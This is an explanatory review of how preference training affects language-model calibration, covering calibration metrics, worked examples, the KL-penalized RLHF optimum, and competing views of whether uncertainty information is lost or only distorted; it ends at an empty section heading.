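# Calibration of language models after preference training: answer probabilities, stated confidence and internal signals

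## What calibration means and where the error might lie

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same idea applies to large language models, which are neural networks that write text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking from that distribution. When the text answers a question, these probabilities imply a degree of confidence in the answer.

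Developers build language models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only predicts how text continues. Everything after that is called post-training, and much of it is preference training, which uses judgments about which of two answers is better. The answer probabilities of base models usually match their accuracy fairly well, but the match usually worsens in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in three recent model families. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Post-training may damage the information a model holds about its own uncertainty, or it may leave that information intact and distort only how it reaches the output.

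One question to a post-trained model shows why this is hard to settle. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with nine billion parameters, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so the right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. When the researchers asked the model whether "BMW" was correct, it gave "true" a probability of 0.941. They had also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to an output. The probe gave "BMW" a score of 0.024.

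They chose this case to illustrate their thesis, so it is probably more extreme than most. It also leaves out the reading ordinary users see, the confidence a model states when asked, which performed poorly in their early tests. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares all four readings on the same 195 trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model got 59% of the answers right but stated an average confidence of 28%, so it was underconfident, whereas most complaints about post-trained models concern overconfidence. Worse, its stated confidence was hardly any higher on right answers than on wrong ones, while the other three readings separated right from wrong quite well. It is unclear which of the four readings, if any, is the model's uncertainty.

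### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. No test set holds enough answers at each exact value to check this, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, averaged with larger bins counting for more:

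$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. A perfect score is zero. ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins and which predictions they put in them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study from the AI company Anthropic, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and, on multiple-choice questions, scored only the most likely option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and scored all four options. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a before-and-after comparison within one paper is more informative.

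A worse weakness of ECE is that a model can bring it close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Such a model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Discrimination is the property it lacks: higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for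 a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and saying 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Much of the later argument relies on the following example. Two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 every time. Model B gives 0.95 on five questions, all of which it gets right, and 0.85 on the other five, of which it gets two right.

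| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ECE after remapping | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after remapping | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Model A's answers fall in one bin, with a gap of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. Model B has a gap of 0.05 in one bin and 0.45 in the other, which average to 0.25, so its ECE is worse. But B's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and A's does not. There are 21 ways to pair one of B's right answers with one of its wrong answers. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, and the two tie in the other six. Counting each tie as half gives (15 + 3)/21, or about 0.86.

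Now replace each stated value by the accuracy observed at that value. A's 0.9 becomes 0.7; B's 0.95 becomes 1.0 and its 0.85 becomes 0.4. Both ECEs drop to zero. The Brier scores do not drop equally, because a Brier score is the sum of two parts: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each stated value, and the scatter of right and wrong answers that remains at that value. For A the parts are 0.04 and 0.21, for B about 0.10 and 0.12. Remapping removes the gap and cannot touch the scatter. A's users end up with an honest 0.7 on everything, and B's users learn which five answers to check. (The remapping here uses the very answers it is scored on. A fair test would fit it on some answers and score it on others.)

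The choice of bins affects ECE even in this small example. If all ten of B's answers go in one bin from 0.8 to 1, B's ECE becomes 0.20, the same as A's.

Tran's measurements on the Qwen model look like this:

| Reading | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.564 |
| Answer probability | 0.230 | 0.852 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.220 | 0.852 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.848 |

Like Model A, stated confidence has a large calibration error and barely ranks right answers above wrong ones. The other three readings have nearly equal AUROC, but their ECE differs by a factor of two. The probe had an advantage on ECE because it was trained on labels of right and wrong answers, while the model's own outputs were not fitted to such labels. Readings with equal AUROC may still flag different answers. Tran calls this part of the single-author preprint exploratory, and the table covers one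 mid-sized model on one dataset.

### What happens in post-training

The standard recipe has three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers of the kind they want and continue training the base model to predict them token by token, much as in pretraining. Next, they have raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to reproduce those choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores so that a larger difference between two answers' scores means a higher predicted chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring one.

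Last comes reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left to itself this would drive the policy far from ordinary text, towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning:

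$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

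Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant without a separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers to adjust the language model's probabilities, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Both methods count as preference training.

An "instruct" model that a company publishes has been through some mixture of these steps, often with further reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Comparing it with its base model measures only their combined effect, so we cannot tell from it whether supervised fine-tuning, a reward model that scores confident answers too highly, or the reinforcement learning itself harmed calibration.

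### Ways of reading a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, which is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in turn, $\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, take the probability of each of A, B, C and D and divide by the sum of the four. Free answers are harder because long answers get low probabilities simply for being long, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token instead. On the Volvo question this raises "BMW" from 0.761 to 0.873 and "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114. With "Volvo" at 0.110, the values add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities of competing answers. Different wordings of the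 same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", also split the probability between them. This is why Kadavath and colleagues expected good calibration only where the model is shown the options before it answers.

Sampling avoids the wording problem. One asks the same question many times, groups the replies that agree in meaning, and calculates each group's share of the samples. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's intrinsic uncertainty as the likelihood of contradictory answers under repeated sampling. The method needs no access to token probabilities, but it takes time and money. It also treats any variation as doubt, although a model asked to name a French river may give a different correct answer each time. And an answer can be missing from the samples altogether. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000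 samples for the Volvo question, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared.

To measure P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, a researcher shows the model the original question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads off the probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, their models' P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50%. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration, and showing the model several of its other samples helped it judge short answers. P(True) is still an output probability, but it measures the model's judgment of an answer and need not match the probability of generating that answer. For example, a model that practically never generates "Volvo Buses" gave it a P(True) of 0.980, though it unfortunately gave "BMW Group" the same score.

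Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, as a percentage or as a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and mapped them to equal steps between 0 and 1. Stated confidence can be collected from any model, even if its developer hides the probabilities, and it is the only confidence measure available to most users. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the model simply reports its answer probability. Altering the hidden state that produces the first token of the answer had no detectable effect on the stated number, while the same alteration just after the answer changed it substantially.

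The last reading is the probe. A typical one, in the form that *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer and computes

$$p(\text{right} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ come from training on questions for which someone has already marked the model's answers. A probe that works on new questions establishes that the hidden states contain information about correctness in a simple form. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a separate matter. Like any other reading, a probe can also rank well and be badly calibrated: on the Volvo question it placed both right answers above all four wrong ones, yet gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and plain "Volvo" only 0.080.

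Published comparisons of confidence measures conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated confidence over answer probabilities and others that favour the probabilities or agreement among samples. It also reports that which measure does best can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

### Three views of the error

According to the output-only view, preference training changes how a model expresses uncertainty but leaves its information about that uncertainty intact. The view originated in a brief experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that an RLHF-trained model was badly miscalibrated and that temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by one constant, largely fixed the problem. Proponents argue that the damage must be shallow if adjusting one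 number undoes most of it. Miao and Ungar (2026) take the strongest form of this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, attributing miscalibrated stated confidence to "a failure to read out signals that are already present". In a base model's hidden states, they found one direction that tracks accuracy and another, almost at right angles to it, that tracks stated confidence. They also found that a direction extracted from base models still changes the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions, and infer that the underlying signal survives post-training, though the direction they transferred was the one for stated confidence, not accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also supports the view, reporting that training a model to state better-calibrated confidence left the geometry of its hidden states nearly unchanged, as one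 would expect if the information was already there.

The internal-change view holds that preference training also degrades or alters the information itself. It has fewer declared defenders, and Xiao and colleagues come closest to giving it a mechanism. They describe preference collapse, in which training on pairs of answers makes the model favour the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not that option is right. If this goes far enough, every answer has a confidence near 1, and the differences between questions that a recalibrator would need are gone. The same training changes weights throughout the network, so there is no obvious reason why the harm should be confined to the last layer. Kadavath and colleagues themselves allowed for something like this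 when they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration beyond what a temperature can fix. Xiao and colleagues also define a "non-calibratable" regime, in which a model is more accurate than the most accurate perfectly calibrated model and so cannot reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. But they place most preference-trained models outside that regime, and their theory is about output probabilities, so advocates of internal change would still have to extend it to hidden states.

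Both of these views assume that a model has a single body of information about its uncertainty, which training either preserves or damages. The no-single-quantity view denies this. It holds that a model has several signals that do different jobs, and that none of them is the true confidence of which the others are poor measures. Tran argues that if two measures respond to different interventions and disagree on the same conversation, they cannot both be estimates of one hidden confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests what these jobs might be. Models there answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Answer probabilities showed no reliable advantage of that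 kind, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. On this account, high stated confidence means something like readiness to stand by the answer, so calling it miscalibrated applies the wrong standard. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between average stated confidence and average answer probability across test settings in instruction-tuned models (r = −0.005), and a weak positive one in base models. That fits the no-single-quantity view, but the paper also notes that tuning may push both measures towards the top of the scale, which would leave little variation to correlate.

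The views differ in what they lead one to expect from three kinds of measurement.

| | Output-only | Internal-change | No-single-quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Survives in the hidden states, and in the outputs too if training only stretched the scale | Falls in every reading, including the best probe | Rises in some readings and falls in others |
| Recalibration | A simple correction restores most of the lost ECE and Brier score | ECE can reach zero, but the Brier score stays worse than the base model's at similar accuracy | Correcting one reading leaves the others as they were |
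| Probes | As accurate on the tuned model as on its base model | Less accurate on the tuned model, even after retraining | Different probes for correctness and for stated confidence, neither with a claim to be the true one |

Model A reached an ECE of zero as easily as Model B did, so successful recalibration is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's original confidence scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Only the Brier score or AUROC shows whether they did.

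A good probe on a tuned model is not enough to show that post-training caused the error, either. Gekhman and colleagues score each reading by the share of right-wrong answer pairs it orders correctly. On the Volvo question, the probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, while the answer probability ordered three. Across three models, the probe beat the best output-based reading by 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. All three were instruction-tuned, so the gap may have opened in post-training or may have been there from the start. Telling these apart requires running the same probe experiment on the base model. It also helps to test the base model's probe, unchanged, on the tuned model. If that probe fails and a newly trained one succeeds, training has moved the information without destroying it, which is a much milder internal change.

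Changes in accuracy complicate all of these comparisons. Post-training often raises accuracy, and the tuned model then makes different errors from the base model. If the easy mistakes disappear and the hard ones stay, AUROC can fall even though the model has as much information about each question as before. A clean test would give both models the same questions and separately analyze the questions whose answers did not change.

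## Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities and preference training does not

Pretraining judges a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the training text. A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 costs it 0.11, and one that it expected with probability 0.1 costs 2.30. On average, a model does best under this rule when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose one continuation follows a certain kind of context a fraction $q$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $p$. The expected loss is

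$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is negative when $p$ is below $q$, zero at $p = q$ and positive when $p$ is above $q$, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.673 for a model that predicts 0.6, 0.696 for one that predicts 0.7 and 0.984 for one that predicts 0.9. With more than two options, the expected loss is the entropy of the true frequencies plus the KL divergence between those frequencies and the model's probabilities. The model cannot change the entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the probabilities match the frequencies. Statisticians call a loss proper if it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

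No real model reaches that global minimum, but calibration requires much less, since even a constant confidence can be calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if it meets a local condition: no simple remapping of its outputs would lower its loss by much.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the argument for language models. Take the set $A$ of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

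$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

Here $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives to those strings and $p(A)$ is their share of the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and training should already have made that change. Kalai and colleagues point out that requiring the two to match at only one threshold is weaker than requiring a low ECE.

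They also conclude that a calibrated base model has to make mistakes. If it has never learned someone's birthday, it has to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So a developer who trains a model to stop producing falsehoods may have to give up some calibration in this sense, even if the training works as intended.

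### From tokens to answers

Log loss scores the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and different strings can express the same answer, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. It is therefore not obvious that a model trained on log loss should be calibrated about answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining might calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. To measure confidence, they sample 50 responses to each question. For trivia questions, another language model groups the answers by meaning; for mathematics, they extract the final answers and compare them as text. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

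If the largest group is right only 60% of the time on questions where it holds 70% of the samples, the model could improve by lowering the probability of every string in that group on those questions, so that the group's total falls to 60% and the other groups rise to fill the gap. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same. This reduces the average loss per question from 0.696 to 0.673, or by about 0.023. The gain is small, but it applies to every question of this kind, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should not leave such easy improvements unused.

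Their argument has three steps, and only one is fully proved. That step is that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. The result holds for any grouping of the answers, and an approximate version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

The argument also assumes that pretraining removes any error whose correction is easy to learn. A theorem from 2024 partly supports this assumption by showing that, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments to a model's predictions, minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little for those adjustments to improve. The theorem does not establish that training a real language model minimizes the loss well enough for this to hold.

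The last step of the argument depends on which corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token, before "Paris" appears. To do that, it has to estimate where its response is heading. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can compute, at each point, how likely its response is to end up in its most probable group of answers, a small additional circuit can make the correction. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but the argument needs it to be easy to learn.

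This implies that a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. One can check this without knowing any correct answers. To measure how predictable the answers were, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. They tested Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes and three response styles on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The models were well calibrated where the adapter predicted their answers well. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is a correlation over at most fifteen combinations of model size and response style, from one model series and one dataset.

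The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Log loss trains a model to match the frequencies in text, and text contains popular mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What the tests found

The main experiments consist of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. The researchers prompted each model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning).

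Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence, as expected if it depends on the answer rather than its phrasing. Model size also made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, so the two kinds of test seem to measure somewhat different things.

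Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The theory gives a reason to expect calibration from training on log loss, but no reason to expect either calibration or miscalibration from other kinds of training, so it doesn't strictly predict the miscalibration of instruct models.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a Zephyr model that adds supervised fine-tuning to it, and another Zephyr model that adds DPO on top of that. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated. Because each model builds on the one before, this comparison reveals more about the cause than the usual one between a base model and a finished product. Most of the miscalibration in these models appeared after preference training. However, they are a single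 lineage of seven-billion-parameter models, and a different supervised dataset might have harmed calibration more.

In their preprint's abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the ICLR 2026 version they blamed "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader phrase fits the DPO result, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, but it is a little too broad for the supervised Zephyr model.

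Preference training isn't the only cause of miscalibration. On the mathematics problems, base models also became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 0.6, but in cases like this that answer is almost always right. The model could lower its loss by putting more weight on that answer, but it can't easily do so because the answer isn't available until the reasoning is done. Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics set.

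Long outputs also cause another problem for base models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own text, a measure of its uncertainty at each step, with its log loss on human text. The two should match, but as the model generates longer text, the entropy per step rises and the quality declines. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, need about as much correction as small ones. This accumulation of error may contribute to the scattered answers of base models that reason at length, though the paper measured text in general and not answers to questions. Either way, it's safer to say that pretraining favours calibrated probabilities for short, direct answers than to say that base models are calibrated.

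### What a KL penalty leads to

Preference training replaces log loss with the KL-penalized reward objective given earlier. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, the policy maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

To find the maximum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

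$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. The constraint fixes that factor, so

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

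*EXACT* (2026) notes that the objective is strictly concave for any $\beta$ above zero, so this is the only maximum. It credits the result to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, which solves the same formula for the reward and fits that reward to the raters' choices. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the new policy as "exponentially tilting" the base policy by reward. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that increases with the answer's reward.

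The correction in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument is also an exponential tilt. The log loss determines the tilt in pretraining, and once the model is calibrated, adjusting a group's confidence cannot reduce that loss. Preference training uses the reward instead, and nothing requires the resulting probabilities to match any frequency.

How preference training affects calibration depends on the reward. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the reference model (for simplicity, the base model) gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, so that over many such questions the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

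The first possibility is that raters simply prefer what the base model already finds likely, so that the reward is proportional to its log-probability, $r(y) = c\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The formula then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

This only sharpens the distribution. With an exponent of 2.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so $T = 2.5$ restores the original values exactly. Kadavath and colleagues fitted the same temperature to their RLHF model.

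Suppose instead that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can learn which answer earns the reward on each training question, but on unseen questions it has to respond the same way to all those that look alike to it. An answer's average reward over those questions is its chance of being right, which is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula multiplies the three base probabilities by $e^{3}$, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^{0.5}$, which gives 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 after rescaling.

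Without a KL penalty, the best policy is to give the first answer every time, which yields an average reward of 0.6. Sampling the answers in proportion to their chances would yield 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward proportional to base log-probability, exponent 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reward for right answers, β = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
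| Reward for right answers, no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No single temperature restores the original probabilities from the second of the two middle rows, even though those rows look almost the same. A temperature divides every gap between log-probabilities by the same number, but restoring the ratio between the first and second answers requires $T = 3.16$, while restoring the ratio between the second and third requires $T = 1.91$. Anyone who knew the reward and $\beta$ could still recover the original probabilities, but this takes more than one adjustable number.

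In both middle rows, the order of the answers within a question stays the same, but the order of confidence across questions, on which AUROC depends, may change. For example, one question might have two answers at 0.6 and 0.4, and another might have one answer at 0.55 and nine at 0.05 each. Under the reward for right answers with $\beta = 0.2$, the top probabilities become 0.80 and 0.94. The model now gives the higher probability to the top answer that is less likely to be right, because the alternatives to that answer were each much less probable. So a fall in the AUROC of answer probabilities doesn't prove that the model has lost information about its uncertainty.

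In the last row, the output does lose that information. Questions on which the base model was 60% sure and 95% sure both end at probability 1, much as Model A in the earlier example gave the same confidence every time, so no recalibration of the answer probabilities can tell them apart. The hidden states may still contain the difference, since the network has to work out which answer is most likely in order to give it. But the objective rewards the network only for finding the top answer, so experiments are needed to show whether the hidden states also keep that answer's margin over the others.

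### How close real training comes to the formula

These are optima, and actual training runs may end up elsewhere. A run that stops early might be better calibrated, because it has moved the policy less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance.

The collapse in the last row is not quite inevitable, even without a penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if several complete responses are correct, any distribution over them earns the maximum reward. But putting all the probability on one of them is also optimal, and the paper argues that such optima are stable under small changes to the input. A small change to the question can make a correct answer wrong, so a policy of this kind can remain fully confident when its answer is wrong.

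A small penalty can also fail to prevent collapse, even when the formula suggests that it should succeed. If valid outputs get a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same amount, so their relative proportions should not change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on toy models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Such models usually can't represent the target distribution exactly. With $\beta = 0.02$, training made 99.6% of the outputs valid but left very little variety. The trained policy's KL divergence from the target averaged 5.86, compared with 0.95 for the best model of the same type, even though only 43% of that model's outputs were valid.

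Because of the direction of the divergence, the training objective severely penalizes a policy for giving probability to outputs that the target almost excludes, but penalizes it much less for leaving out some of what the target includes. A model that can't match the target therefore does best by concentrating its probability on a few outputs that the target clearly includes. Large language models are far more flexible than these toy models, so they may come closer to the formula, but their targets are also much more complicated.

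*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example above, this would restore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model would be right only 46% of the time instead of 60%, because it would have to give less likely answers some of the time for its answer frequencies to match those probabilities.

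### Policy or forecast

Preference training turns a model's output distribution from a forecast of how text continues into a policy for what to say. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% will carry it on every day with a 60% chance, but she is not predicting that rain is certain. Similarly, a tuned model that is 60% sure of its best answer may give that answer every time. Its probability of giving the answer is then 1, which would be overconfident only if it were a forecast that the answer is correct.

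The usual way of grading answers encourages such a policy. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Rewarding only correctness does not make an accurate report of confidence the best output, though training can use other rewards that do.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy that should find the single best output, when it is a generative model that should represent a range of outputs. The model's distribution then collapses, and one consequence, they mention in a footnote, is that nobody can read the model's uncertainty from it.

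They see the KL penalty as the cure. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the shape of Bayes's rule: the reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ plays the part of the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. The training objective fits this reading, because one can rewrite it as

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means moving the policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this variational inference.

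Updating a calibrated prior on genuine evidence gives a calibrated posterior, but the rewards in these examples do not supply such evidence, so the Bayesian analogy fails. A reward proportional to the base model's own log-probability adds no information about the question, yet the update raises the prior to the power 2.5, in effect counting the same information two and a half times. The reward for right answers also adds no evidence on an unseen question, because the model's estimate of that reward comes entirely from its existing probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more cautiously describes a generalized Bayesian update with a "pseudo-likelihood", and adds that practical algorithms optimize only approximations of this objective. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and warn that the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for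 what people want.

Korbak also published a version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, under the title *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. Several readers objected that collapse is often the right outcome. One wrote that a model should usually pick the output that looks best given its beliefs, and that choosing at random is not optimal. This reader argued that if users want ten different samples, the reward should favour variety, and that staying close to web text is only a shortcut to it. The reader still valued the KL penalty for keeping the model exploring and for stopping it from getting ahead of the reward model. Another commenter expected that a well-tuned algorithm could do without the explicit penalty, because the algorithm already limits how fast the policy changes.

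Others defended the original distribution. One argued that if feedback on hard questions will never be reliable, staying near existing data protects against training on mistaken feedback, and that fidelity to the data is a principle rather than a hack for anyone who wants a model to predict the world well. Korbak answered that the dispute depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a probability distribution, such as an oracle that stores knowledge. A critic replied that the paper had never made this motivation clear, and disagreed with its claim that a model should not always produce the best output, even when one exists.

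The critics are right that a high ECE on a model's answer probabilities doesn't show an error of judgment, since a policy that always gives its best answer hasn't made one. But an engineer who uses those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check needs them to forecast how likely each answer is to be correct. If training has turned them into a policy, they will mislead her even if the policy is a good one.

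## Answer probabilities before and after post-training

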